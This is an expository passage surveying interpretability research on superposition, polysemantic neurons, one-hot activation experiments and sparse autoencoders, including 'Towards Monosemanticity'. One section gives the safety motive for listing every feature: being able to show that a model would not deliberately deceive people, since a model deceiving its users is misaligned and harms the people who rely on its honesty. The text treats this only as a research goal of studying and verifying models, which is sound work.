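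The proof concerns very large networks. When the inputs are not in superposition, the required width for m features is proportional to (log m)⁸. For 100 features, (log m)⁸ is about 200,000, far more than the 4,950 neurons of the simple solution. The result shows that large savings are possible in principle, but it provides little information about networks of toy size.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that for a broad class of tasks that includes these pairwise ones, computing m′ features takes at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons. Leaving out constants, that is about 3,700 neurons for a million features. Storing a million features can take closer to log m′ neurons, or about 14, when few are active at once. Computation therefore limits superposition much more than storage does. Even so, this limit would let the number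 of features a layer computes grow almost with the square of its width.

Neither proof shows which solution a network will learn in training. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks on the pairwise task, typically with 100 inputs, 1,000 neurons and three active inputs. The networks learned a different solution from the one Hänni and colleagues constructed. Each neuron was connected to every input with one of two weights, for example 0.1 or −0.25, in an apparently random pattern.

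For any two inputs, this splits the neurons into four groups. In group A both inputs have the positive weight, in group C both have the negative weight, and in groups B1 and B2 the signs differ. If we ignore all other inputs and use a small bias of 0.05, one neuron from each group gives

$$4\,(A + C - B_1 - B_2)$$

which equals 1 if both inputs are present and 0 otherwise. When both are present, A is 0.25 and the other three are 0. When only one is present, A and one of the B neurons are both 0.15 and cancel out. Averaging over many neurons in each group reduces the noise from other inputs.

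Every neuron therefore contributed to every output, even when Newgas supplied 4,950 neurons, enough for each pair to have its own. Training did not find the monosemantic solution that this width allowed, so widening a network may not be enough to remove superposition. However, the training penalised large weights, and a different penalty might have favoured separate neurons.

In 2025 Braun and colleagues presented a network with 50 neurons that seemed to compute the ReLU of 100 inputs. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found an unintended shortcut. The network's residual connection, which carried the input past the neurons, had mixed a little of each input into the target outputs for the others. The network's advantage came from predicting this mixture, and it vanished when they removed the mixing.

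Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then repeated the cleaned-up task with features that were present 2 percent of the time, in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. Heimersheim had also worked on the earlier critique. When trained on the usual squared error, the network computed half the features perfectly and ignored the rest. When trained on the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 about equally well. The best method without superposition had a fourth-power loss about 26 times as high as the network's.

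The fourth power matters because it penalizes large errors more heavily. One error of 1 and four errors of 0.5 give the same total squared error. Raised to the fourth power, the single error still contributes 1, but the four smaller ones contribute only 0.25 in total. The penalty for ignoring a feature completely is therefore relatively large.

In the resulting network, each feature activated its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to the sets of 10 to 12 features. To check that these sets identified the features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations that one feature produced to another feature's neurons. The strongest output was then the second feature in every case they tried. They also replaced the trained weights with a simple design based on three numbers and a suitable choice of sets, and the loss was within about 12 percent of the trained network's.

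Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, found a similar contrast across 400 small networks. Training with squared error left at least one feature that no linear rule with a threshold could reliably detect, even when that feature was active alone. After training with the fourth power of the error, such rules could detect every feature when up to four were active at once, and up to ten in the widest networks.

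These results don't directly contradict the absolute-value experiment, although that experiment used squared error. Elhage and colleagues put a ReLU and a bias after the output weights, and these can remove interference. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network has neither. This probably explains much of the difference, since the purely linear toy model also gained nothing from superposition under squared error. In a transformer, an MLP layer adds its output to the residual stream without a ReLU, so any filtering has to happen in a later layer. Language models also train on cross-entropy loss rather than either of these losses. Small networks can compute in superposition, but whether they do depends on details of the loss and the output, and nobody has yet matched these details to those of a language model.

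### Why the team wanted a list of every feature

Elhage and colleagues cared about superposition mainly because of safety. They wanted to be able to say that a model would never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. Finding some harmless features isn't enough to support such a claim, because an undiscovered one might be harmful. With a complete list of a model's features, researchers could make claims about all of them, including any that pose dangers they hadn't thought to look for.

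A model that understands the world has to represent deception, just as a person who never lies still knows what a lie is, so such a list would not show that the model has no feature for deception. The team had a subtler claim in mind, for example that none of the features related to deception take part in certain circuits. Proving that also requires understanding the circuits, so the list would only be a step towards a guarantee.

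If a layer has no superposition and each feature has its own neuron, a list of the neurons is also a list of the features. Conversely, someone who knows all the feature directions can, with high probability, use compressed sensing to expand the layer's activations into those of a larger network without superposition. The team therefore treated removing superposition and listing the features as equivalent problems, and called any method that could list all the features a solution to superposition.

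Studying one kind of text at a time would not be enough to support a safety claim, which has to hold for every kind of input, including kinds researchers never tested. A layer that shows little superposition on, say, legal documents may still have a lot of it overall.

The team proposed three remedies: train models without superposition, find the feature directions in an ordinary model after training, or combine the two. They thought all three would work if performance didn't matter, and that all three looked very difficult for large language models.

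### Finding the directions afterwards

Finding the directions in a finished model is a sparse coding problem, like the one Arora and colleagues had solved for word vectors. One collects a layer's activations on many tokens in a matrix H and looks for two matrices whose product approximates it:

$$H \approx AB$$

Each row of B is a feature direction, and each row of A gives each feature's strength on one token. Most entries of A must be zero. B can have many more rows than the layer has neurons.

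The great advantage is that the model stays unchanged, so its performance can't suffer. But researchers would no longer know how many features to look for, whereas in a monosemantic model they could count the neurons. The directions would also be "virtual neurons", one step removed from the network's actual units. For a large model, H might have millions of columns and billions of rows, and there might be a thousand times as many features as neurons. The team expected this to be a major engineering challenge, but it became their main approach in 2023.

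A combined approach would train a model with less superposition, or with an architecture that makes the feature directions easier to find, and then search for them. If training has settled on the amount of superposition that gives the lowest loss, the loss curve is flat at that point, so reducing superposition slightly should barely raise the loss.

### Training models without superposition

Removing superposition from the toy models turned out to be easy. The team added a penalty on the sum of the hidden activations' absolute values, known as an L1 penalty:

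$$\text{loss} + \lambda\,\|h\|_1$$

This penalty favours features that line up with neurons. A feature that activates one neuron at strength 1 adds 1 to the sum. If the same feature activates four neurons at strength 1/2 each, its vector has the same length but adds 2. The penalty also removes features whose importance is too low to justify their activation, so the loss on the original task rises.

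The phase changes gave the team another reason for hope. The toy models switched sharply between arrangements with superposition and arrangements without it, which suggested that every model might have some regime where superposition disappears completely rather than just shrinking.

When all five neurons in the ten-feature toy network were monosemantic, the network represented only five features and ignored the other five. That was the best solution for dense features, which constantly interfere with each other when they share neurons, but it would lose a lot of useful information if the features were rare.

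Many features of language are probably very rare. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that language models had learned about several members of their own group, whose names presumably made up far less than one in a million tokens. They expected a model with superposition to perform as well as a monosemantic model with several times as many neurons. Removing superposition without adding neurons would therefore probably reduce performance a great deal.

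The best argument for optimism in "Toy Models of Superposition" was that the real constraint is the computation companies pay for, not the number of neurons. Computation grows with the number of neurons only because a standard model computes every neuron on every token. A mixture of experts splits a layer into blocks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each input. If a model runs one block in eight, it can have about eight times as many neurons for roughly the same amount of computation. For instance, neurons that deal with German needn't run on French text.

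In the ideal case, a model would use compute only for neurons that are active. Suppose a polysemantic neuron responds to five features, each present on 1 percent of tokens and never together, so that it is active on 5 percent of tokens. Five separate neurons, each active on 1 percent, would use the same total compute and cause no interference. The team's preliminary calculations also suggested that superposition was not the best choice when each activation used compute, although its disadvantage disappeared in the limit.

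The team admitted this ideal was probably too optimistic. Real mixtures of experts switch whole blocks on and off, so they save computation only if neurons needed together are in the same block. The extra neurons also take up memory even when idle. Elhage and colleagues offered mixtures of experts as a reason to think competitive models without superposition might be possible, but did not claim that mixtures of experts were the right design. Researchers have since built several versions intended to be interpretable.

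A model without superposition would have been useful for research even if it performed badly. Nobody knows the true features in an ordinary language model, so researchers have nothing to check a proposed list against. A model without superposition might reveal the true features and help researchers study how other models store them.

The team therefore thought they could probably build some model without superposition, and that the main risk was that it would perform poorly. They also assumed that such a model's features would line up with its neurons. Their experiments over the following year showed that this assumption was wrong for language models.

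## Why neurons stayed polysemantic when superposition was removed, 2022–2023

Anthropic's team trained language models that could not use superposition, and their neurons were still polysemantic. Before that, in late 2022, it had seemed possible that neurons would become monosemantic if a network had enough of them and training started from the right initial parameters. Three researchers had trained toy models in which almost every feature had its own neuron, without the models performing worse.

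### Toy models with a neuron for almost every feature

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained small networks to recover features that were already in superposition. There were 512 features, each present in one example out of 64, so an average example contained eight. A fixed random matrix compressed the 512 values into 64 numbers, and a single layer of ReLU neurons, trained on squared error, had to recover the original values. Because the compression happened before the network, the researchers could add neurons without changing the task. They usually used 1,024, twice the number of features.

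To score a neuron, they switched on one feature at a time and divided the neuron's strongest response by the sum of its responses. A neuron that responds to only one feature scores 1, and they counted neurons scoring above 0.999 as monosemantic. This test is far stricter than the one in the SoLU study, and they could use it only because they knew every feature.

Networks trained at different learning rates (how much each training step adjusts the weights) all reached the same loss, but higher rates produced many more monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and five had two. The other four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999. So networks can perform equally well and still differ greatly in how easy they are to interpret, as the SoLU team had hoped.

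The monosemantic neurons all had moderately negative biases, which filter out weak interference as they did in Anthropic's toy models. Jermyn and colleagues therefore tried starting every bias near −1. At that value no neuron fires and training can't begin, so they applied a slow decay that shrank the biases towards zero until neurons started firing, and removed it for the second half of training. The resulting networks were highly monosemantic at every learning rate, with about the same loss as before. An L1 penalty on the activations worked about as well, but with a slightly higher loss.

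Each of these networks still contained 65 neurons that responded to most of the features, one more than the number of inputs. The count rose with the number of inputs, from 33 such neurons with 32 inputs to 130 with 128. Jermyn and colleagues worked out that together these neurons raise every output slightly, in proportion to the feature's apparent strength. This improves the guesses, because even a faint signal has some chance of being real. None of the 65 neurons has a meaning of its own, but a person can understand what they do as a group.

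With 256 to 512 neurons, the more monosemantic networks had slightly higher loss than the less monosemantic ones, and they did better only once neurons outnumbered features. The researchers tried to reduce the computation the extra neurons required by removing connections at random, but this raised the loss so much that a narrower, fully connected layer did better for the same amount of computation. Monosemantic neurons became scarcer when an average example contained more than about 16 features, and almost none remained at around 128. On a second task, computing absolute values, the biases had to change more slowly for the method to work. SoLU networks behaved so differently that the researchers stopped testing them before reaching a clear result.

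A language model is a much harder case, because nobody knows how many features would each need a neuron. Width isn't always enough in toy models either. Newgas's later networks had a neuron available for every pair of inputs, but still spread each output over all the neurons.

### Capacity and activation functions

A month earlier, *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) had offered a theory of when features share neurons. It treats what Elhage and colleagues called a feature's dimensionality as the feature's capacity, meaning its share of a fixed total that the network divides among its features.

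If each addition to a feature's capacity reduces the loss by less than the one before, it is best to spread capacity over many features, and they end up sharing neurons. If each addition reduces the loss by more than the one before, each feature should get either a whole dimension or nothing.

To calculate the returns exactly, Scherlis and colleagues used neurons that square their input. The network had to output a single number, the sum of v_i x_i², where v_i is the importance of feature i. With the features scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, the expected squared error is

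$$(\kappa-1)\sum_i\big(\|W_i\|^2-v_i\big)^2 \;+\; 2\sum_{i\neq j}(W_i\cdot W_j)^2$$

The first sum measures how badly the network represents each feature, and the second measures interference. The number κ is the kurtosis, the average of x_i⁴, which is large when a feature is usually zero and occasionally far from it. Returns diminish when κ is above 3, the value for a normal distribution.

Sparse features pass that threshold easily. If a feature is present with probability p and its values when present are uniformly distributed around zero, its kurtosis κ is 9/(5p), which is above 3 whenever p is below 0.6. A feature present 1 percent of the time has a kurtosis of 180. Scherlis and colleagues' formula implies that features this rare can share capacity even if the most important one matters about 90 times as much as the least important.

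They then repeated the experiment with ReLU and GeLU, using six features and either three or five dimensions. The results were broadly the same for all three activation functions. With mild sparsity, a feature switched abruptly from being ignored to having a full dimension, and with high sparsity there was a region where features shared dimensions.

The architecture affected how features shared neurons. In Anthropic's toy model, features formed small separate groups, often antipodal pairs, so after a suitable rotation each neuron would represent only a few features. In the model that Scherlis and colleagues built, all the features that shared neurons formed one large group, and no rotation could confine each feature to a few neurons. They concluded that changing the architecture might give some control over polysemanticity. That seems right, but none of the activation functions they tried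 prevented sharing when features were very sparse, as the features of language probably are.

### One active neuron at a time

Anthropic's team knew about both results when it tried to build language models without superposition. Bricken and colleagues reported in October 2023 that the team had made several attempts to force activations to be sparse during training. The most extreme was a model with one-hot activations, in which only one neuron in a layer can be active at a time.

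One-hot activations make superposition impossible, because the activation vector always lies along one neuron's axis, and the axes are all perpendicular. A one-hot layer also lacks the weak background activity that seemed to carry hidden features in SoLU models.

Bricken and colleagues found that the neurons were still not cleanly interpretable, because a single neuron could respond to several features. They had expected poor performance to be the main obstacle, but after a long investigation they judged the approach "more fundamentally non-viable".

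The team seems to have reached this view gradually. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) describes several months of ad hoc experiments on superposition in real models, some of them interesting but inconclusive. At that point, the team said only that there would be no very easy solution and that they would concentrate on finding feature directions in already trained models.

When Bricken and colleagues explained why they abandoned the architectural approach, they gave no figures for the one-hot models. They didn't report the models' size, how much their loss rose, or what share of their neurons was interpretable, and they didn't describe any individual neuron. The experimental evidence is therefore hard to assess, and the case rests mostly on a theoretical example that the team offered to explain the result.

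### Four features and one neuron

The example has a single neuron that is either on or off. Each input contains exactly one of four features, A, B, C or D, and each feature determines the next token. The network must assign probabilities to the four tokens using only the neuron's state. Training uses cross-entropy loss, which is −ln P when the network assigns probability P to the correct token.

| Neuron fires on | Loss when on | Loss when off | Average loss |
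|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | ln 3 | (3/4) ln 3, about 0.82 |
| A and B | ln 2 | ln 2 | ln 2, about 0.69 |

If the neuron fires only on A, the network predicts A's token with certainty, but in the other three quarters of cases it can only narrow the answer to three tokens. If the neuron fires on A and B, the network can always narrow the answer to two. The second arrangement has the lower loss, so training favors a polysemantic neuron. This does not involve superposition, because there is only one neuron and its direction has nothing to overlap with.

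The advantage of the polysemantic neuron grows quickly with the number of features. Bricken and colleagues worked out only the case of four, but the calculation extends easily. Suppose there are k equally common features and the neuron fires on s of them, a fraction q = s/k. The network then guesses among s tokens when the neuron is on and among k − s when it is off, so the loss is

$$q\ln s+(1-q)\ln(k-s)=\ln k-H(q)$$

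$$H(q)=-q\ln q-(1-q)\ln(1-q)$$

H(q) is the entropy of the neuron's on/off split, which measures how much information its state gives the network. It reaches its maximum, ln 2, when the neuron is on half the time, so an even split gives the lowest loss for any even number of features. With 1,000 features, a neuron that fires on one of them reduces the loss by about 0.008, while one that fires on 500 reduces it by 0.69, almost 90 times as much.

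If the features are not equally common, the loss is the entropy of the features minus the entropy of the split, and the best neuron is still the one that is on closest to half the time. A monosemantic neuron would be ideal for a feature that occurs in half of all inputs, but few features of language are anywhere near that common.

### Why squared error is different

Bricken and colleagues noted that the problem need not arise with squared error. A similar calculation shows why. Suppose the correct output is a list of k numbers, with 1 for the right token and 0 for all the others. If the network knows only that the token is one of s, its best output is 1/s for each of those, and the squared error is 1 − 1/s. The average over both states of the neuron is

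$$\frac{s}{k}\Big(1-\frac{1}{s}\Big)+\frac{k-s}{k}\Big(1-\frac{1}{k-s}\Big)=\frac{k-2}{k}$$

The error does not depend on s. With four features, it is 0.5 whether the neuron fires on one feature or two, so training does not favor either outcome.

Squared error mostly rewards certainty about one answer, which a monosemantic neuron provides, while cross-entropy also rewards partial knowledge. Under cross-entropy, narrowing 1,000 candidates to 500 reduces the loss by ln 2, as much as narrowing two to one. Under squared error, the first step reduces the loss only from 0.999 to 0.998, while the second reduces it from 0.5 to 0.

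With squared error, a small difference in frequency is enough to favour the monosemantic neuron. If A occurs in 30 percent of inputs and the other three features share the rest equally, a neuron that fires only on A gives an error of 0.467, compared with 0.496 for one that fires on A and B. With cross-entropy, the neuron that fires on A and B gives the lower loss, 0.69 compared with 0.77.

Using squared error removes only one incentive to mix features. Scherlis and colleagues used it throughout, and their features still shared neurons because of superposition. Anthropic turned instead to training sparse autoencoders on a finished model's activations to find its feature directions, but squared error may not entirely prevent mixing there either. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that the units of a sparse autoencoder can themselves mix features that frequently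 occur together.

### From the example to language models

Bricken and colleagues concluded that architectural changes could not make language models fully monosemantic, because those models train on cross-entropy. This conclusion goes far beyond their example of one neuron and four features, and some of the example's simplifications matter more than others.

Treating the neuron as binary understates the problem, because real neurons have graded outputs. Suppose this one takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 for A, B, C and D. The network can compute scores for the four tokens by multiplying the activation by 0, 10, 20 and 30 and adding biases of 0, −5, −20 and −45. At an activation of 2 the scores are 0, 15, 20 and 15, so C wins. The right token wins by at least 5 in every case, and the average loss is about 0.01. A single neuron can thus represent all four features almost perfectly by being as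 polysemantic as possible. With squared error and a linear output, the loss would stay at 0.5 whatever four values the neuron used, provided they weren't all the same.

The example also leaves out the rest of the network, and including it can increase the advantage of polysemantic neurons. Suppose an attention layer has already determined whether the feature belongs to the pair A and C or the pair B and D. A neuron that fires on both A and B is then enough to identify the feature, so the loss falls to zero. A neuron that fires only on A can't distinguish B from D, which leaves a loss of (1/2) ln 2, or about 0.35.

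The number of neurons is a more serious weakness of the example. With one neuron each for A, B and C, the network could recognise D by none of them firing. All three neurons would be monosemantic and the loss would be zero. The incentive to mix features exists only when there are too few neurons for this.

The same is true of a one-hot layer, which in effect sorts inputs into as many groups as it has neurons. Suppose it has 100 neurons for 1,000 exclusive, equally common features. If each neuron covers ten features, the loss is ln 10, or 2.3. If 99 neurons are monosemantic and the last one covers the remaining 901 features, the loss is 6.1. With 1,000 neurons, however, each feature can have its own neuron and the loss is zero.

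This largely reconciles the one-hot models with the toy models of 2022. Jermyn and colleagues had twice as many neurons as features, so no features had to share a neuron. Their squared-error loss also did not reward the networks for combining features in one neuron just to narrow down the answer, and with eight features active at once, a neuron with two meanings would often have caused errors. The change of loss is therefore only part of the explanation. Jermyn and Schiefer later worked on *Towards Monosemanticity*, so the team that gave up on the architectural approach knew about the earlier success.

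A one-hot layer is the design least likely to give a language model enough neurons, because it can't use separate neurons for features that occur together. A word may be French, a noun and part of a contract, but only one neuron can fire on it. Twenty independent yes-or-no properties have more than a million combinations, while a one-hot layer with 2,048 neurons has only 2,048 states. Its neurons would have to group many different situations even if training had no other reason to mix them. The failure of one-hot models is therefore weak evidence about designs that allow, say, 50 active neurons, although superposition becomes possible again in those designs.

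Rare features are hard to give their own neurons in any design. In a one-hot layer of n neurons, entropy is highest when each neuron is on about equally often, so a feature that occurs on much less than 1/n of tokens will tend to share a neuron with other features. The model that Bricken and colleagues studied in detail had 512 neurons, which puts the threshold at about 0.2 percent. Text in Arabic script made up 0.13 percent of that model's training tokens, so even a feature for the entire script would fall below the threshold. Widening the layer lowers the threshold, but some features will probably always be too rare to reach it.

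The assumption that features never occur together is quite realistic for some features but not for others. A passage is rarely both Korean and an HTTP request (the message a browser sends to a website), so one neuron can cover both and will rarely have to signal them at once. Grammatical features constantly occur together, so sharing a neuron between them would do more harm.

### Is "A or B" a feature?

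*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) calls a neuron polysemantic only if it responds to unrelated features. The neuron in Anthropic's example, which fires on both A and B, might not meet that definition. If A is French and B is Spanish, the neuron might simply detect Romance languages.

In the example, pairing A with B, C or D gives the same loss, so if the features were French, Spanish, Python and HTML, training would be as likely to pair French with Python as with Spanish. Real features, however, often predict overlapping sets of tokens. Suppose that A and B each lead to a shared token half the time and to a token of their own otherwise, and that C and D do the same with a different shared token. A neuron that groups A with B gives a loss of 1.04, whereas one that groups A with C gives 1.39. Cross-entropy would then be lower for groups whose members predict similar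 tokens, and people might well recognise some of those groups as concepts.

Ordinary models contain some neurons that respond to a broad category and others that respond to a mixture of unrelated things. In their one-layer transformer, Bricken and colleagues found one neuron that responds to various non-English languages, which can at least be described as a category. Another responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, which are hard to describe as one. The team judged that the one-hot neurons weren't cleanly interpretable, which suggests that many responded to mixtures. But the team published no examples, so other researchers can't check how many just responded to broad categories.

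Training also does not always reach the arrangement with the lowest loss. Jermyn and colleagues changed which solution training reached by changing only the learning rate or the initial biases. Their competing solutions had equal loss, however, and steering a network towards a monosemantic solution with higher loss would be harder. It might still be possible with an added penalty or a different training objective, especially in a research model that doesn't have to compete commercially.

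The example convincingly explains why sparse activations don't guarantee monosemantic neurons. It also shows that the usual training objective favors polysemantic neurons whenever neurons are scarce. It doesn't prove that no architecture could produce a fully monosemantic language model, and Bricken and colleagues presented that conclusion as a belief based on their reasoning and experiments. The argument leaves open the more modest goal of a model in which most neurons are monosemantic, or in which the common features have their own neurons.

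### Other routes to polysemantic neurons

Anthropic's example is one of several ways neurons can become polysemantic without superposition. For instance, features may have perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by feature directions and whether a decoder can recover the features, not by what neurons respond to.

Even in a privileged basis, training only weakly favors aligning sparse features with individual neurons. If two features rarely occur together, mixing them across two neurons rarely causes an error, so separating them barely reduces the loss. Random variation in training, or a penalty on large weights, can easily outweigh this preference.

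Sometimes the computation itself requires mixing. A layer can multiply two numbers x and y with the identity

$$xy=\frac{(x+y)^2-(x-y)^2}{4}$$

by using neurons that approximate the two squares. Each neuron then responds to both x and y, although there are only two quantities to represent. Whether such a neuron is polysemantic depends on whether one regards x and y as the features, or x + y and x − y.

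Features also don't have to be directions. The neuron with four levels stored A, B, C and D as different amounts of activation along one axis, so superposition's assumption that features are directions doesn't apply to it. In January 2024 Anthropic reported that forcing sparse activations on a one-layer transformer could also lead it to use nonlinear representations.

Some neurons may only look polysemantic. A neuron that fires on "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money may be responding to the word rather than to two unrelated concepts. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that earlier studies of polysemantic neurons had not checked whether the inputs that activate a neuron share a word form.

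*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) showed that polysemanticity can arise by accident, even in networks with plenty of neurons for all their features. Training begins with random weights, so each feature is slightly more strongly connected to one neuron than to the others. An L1 penalty on activations then strengthens the largest connection and removes the rest. If two unrelated features begin with their strongest connection to the same neuron, that neuron may end up representing both.

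With n features and m neurons, two given features have a 1/m chance of starting with the same favourite. There are about n²/2 pairs, so we should expect about n²/(2m) collisions. In about half of them the two features have weights of the same sign, so they interfere, and one is forced off the neuron. In the other half the signs are opposite and the ReLU at the output removes the interference, so the collision does no harm and survives. That leaves about

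$$\frac{n^2}{4m}$$

polysemantic neurons. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, and the results followed this formula closely. It predicts 64 polysemantic neurons at the smallest width and still 4 at the largest, where there are 16 neurons for every feature. Getting the expected number below one would take more than 16,384 neurons, and the required width grows with the square of the number of features.

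Elhage and colleagues had used an L1 penalty to remove superposition from their toy models, but the same penalty makes this accidental sharing possible. Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons' activations can have a similar effect.

Each training example in the experiment contained only one feature, which probably matters a lot. If two features with opposite signs on the same neuron sometimes occurred together, they would partly cancel, and training would tend to separate them. Unrelated features seldom coincide in real text, so this pressure might be weak, but the experiment didn't measure how strong it would have to be. Accidental sharing should be easier to prevent than the sharing in Anthropic's example, because it doesn't lower the loss, so a better choice of initial weights might avoid it without hurting performance.

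## October 2023: learned directions replace neurons

While Anthropic's team was finding that very sparse layers still had polysemantic neurons, it was also trying another remedy from 2022, which was to search an ordinary model's activations for feature directions without changing the model. Bricken and colleagues published the results in *Towards Monosemanticity* on 4 October 2023. They analyzed learned directions in activation space and used neurons mainly as a baseline.

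"Towards Monosemanticity" studied a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer, which it described as perhaps the simplest language model that nobody deeply understood. The model had a 128-dimensional residual stream and 512 ReLU neurons in its MLP layer, and it was trained on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public text dataset. Because the model had only one layer, the researchers could calculate a feature's effect on the next-token scores from the weights, as the SoLU team had done for neurons.

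### The sparse autoencoder

The aim is to write each activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a long list, or dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

Each d_i is a direction of length 1, f_i is its strength on this token, and b is a fixed offset. Bricken and colleagues call the learned directions "features". "Learned feature" is the safer term, because it takes experiments to determine whether the directions match properties that the network itself represents.

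An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. This one has an encoder, which computes the strengths, and a decoder, which rebuilds the vector from them:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x-b)+b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b$$

The columns of W_d are the directions. Training minimises the squared error plus an L1 penalty on the strengths:

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$$

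If x − b is s times a single direction, and only that direction is in use, the loss is (s − f)² + λf. The loss is smallest at f = s − λ/2, or at f = 0 if s is below λ/2. The penalty therefore removes weak features and makes strong ones look slightly weaker. The directions need a fixed length because the network could otherwise double every direction and halve every strength, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

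The team trained each autoencoder on about 8 billion activation vectors, after noticing that more data seemed to make the learned features sharper. The dictionaries ranged from 512 directions, one per neuron, to 131,072. Most of the analysis concerns a dictionary of 4,096 directions. Its autoencoder has about 4.2 million weights, 32 times as many as the MLP layer whose activations it describes.

Some directions stop being used during training, so the team periodically reset them to match inputs that the autoencoder reconstructed badly. Even so, 168 of the 4,096 directions were never active in a sample of 100 million examples, and another 292 were active less than once in a million and had other odd properties. The team left both groups out of its later tests.

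### Why recovery depends on sparsity

A dictionary with more directions than dimensions is overcomplete, so an activation vector alone doesn't determine how strongly each direction is active. In the earlier example of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, the directions cancel when equally active, so raising all three strengths by the same amount leaves the vector unchanged. Strengths of (1, 0, 0), (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (3, 2, 2) all produce the same vector.

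If we know that few features are active at once, (1, 0, 0) is the obvious choice, and it also has the smallest L1 penalty. But if the true feature values were (3, 2, 2), the method would return the wrong answer, and nothing in the output would reveal the error. The method can work only if the features are sparse, which is also the condition that makes superposition useful.

Finding the sparsest answer exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Good approximate methods exist, and the team tried several classic ones but had significant problems with overfitting. It chose the sparse autoencoder partly because autoencoders are easy to train on billions of examples.

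The team also worried that the classic methods were too strong. They might extract information from the activations that the model's own later layers can't use, since the network isn't solving an NP-hard problem on every token. An autoencoder's encoder is one linear map followed by a ReLU, much like half of an MLP layer, so the information it can extract is closer to what the model can use. But autoencoders were more fragile and more sensitive to their training settings, as Anthropic had noted that May.

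Nobody knew how many directions to look for. In May the team had proposed estimating the number from the total information needed to store the dictionary of directions and their strengths. On artificial data compressed into 32 dimensions, the best trade-off between information and error occurred at the true number of features. On the transformer's activations, however, this measure didn't generally agree with how interpretable the learned features seemed. Bricken and colleagues instead relied on inspecting features by hand, checking how often they were active, measuring the reconstruction error and testing the method on toy models.

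### A feature that no neuron matches

One learned feature responds to Arabic script, which is used for languages including Arabic, Farsi and Urdu. Such text was very rare in the training data but made up 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share was 25 percent when the feature was barely active and 98 percent at activations above 5.

Like the SoLU neurons, this feature is clean at high activations and mixed at low ones. Here, however, Bricken and colleagues examined the whole range, and most of the feature's total activation came from Arabic script. The feature also missed some Arabic text. In a handful of random examples, it did not activate on the prefix "al-" ("the"), but a different Arabic-script feature was active in exactly those places.

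When the researchers subtracted the feature from the activations, the model became worse at predicting Arabic-script tokens. This is good evidence that the model uses the feature's direction, because the autoencoder had learned only from activations, not from the model's predictions.

The Arabic script feature would have been hard to find by studying individual neurons. The researchers looked through the 20 strongest examples for every neuron and found Arabic script in only one example, for a neuron whose other examples were nearly all English. The feature's direction has weights with an absolute value of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons, and the three largest in magnitude are negative. The neuron whose activity correlates best with the feature responds to various non-English languages, and Arabic script accounts for only a small part of its activity.

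The team then repeated the procedure on a second transformer that differed only in its random seed. The closest feature there had a correlation of 0.91 with the original. Across all features in the dictionary, the median correlation with the best match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The learned features are therefore more reproducible than the neurons, at least between two models with the same design and data.

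Neel Nanda, then an outside researcher, replicated the main results on a one-layer model with GeLU neurons. He found that about 4 percent of the learned directions were well explained by a single neuron and another 4 percent by two to ten neurons. The other 92 percent were spread over many neurons. The neuron axes were still statistically special, so the privileged basis had some effect, but very few features aligned with individual neurons.

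### Blinded and automated ratings

Bricken and colleagues had chosen the Arabic feature because a computer can easily recognise the script. To assess typical features, Adam Jermyn, a co-author, rated a random set of features and neurons without knowing which were which. Relying on strong firings had undermined the SoLU study, so he judged examples from 11 evenly spaced bands of activation.

The score, out of 14, combined his confidence in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the text and the feature's effect on the next token. He scored 412 bands from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he could not form any hypothesis.

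Ratings from a single person who was also an author are weak evidence, and the blinding may have been imperfect. In random text, neurons were inactive on only 54 percent of tokens on average, compared with 88 percent for learned features, so the rater could have recognized some neurons by how often they were active. But the gap in ratings is so large that bias is unlikely to explain most of it. A more important limit is that the study compared learned features only with neurons from an ordinary, very narrow layer, not with SoLU neurons.

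The team also automated the test. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote a short explanation of a feature or neuron from examples, then used that explanation in a separate session to predict its activation on 540 unseen tokens. The predictions were better for learned features than for neurons. Claude also judged which tokens a feature or neuron would make more likely to come next. It was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

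A control experiment shows that the next-token test deserves more trust than the activation test. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the numbers inside each of the transformer's weight matrices, which destroyed whatever it had learned, and trained an autoencoder on the result. On the activation test, features from the shuffled model had a higher median score than those from the real one. Many of them responded to every instance of one token, a pattern that is trivial to explain and predict. On the next-token test, the shuffled model's features scored about 50 percent. A good activation score can therefore reflect patterns in the text alone, so tying a feature to the trained model requires evidence of its effect on the output.

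To measure how much of the MLP layer the features account for, the team replaced the layer's real activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The model kept 79 percent of the reduction in loss that the layer provides, or 94.5 percent with the largest dictionary. These percentages are less impressive than they seem, because the team found that a transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP layer could reach similarly high ones.

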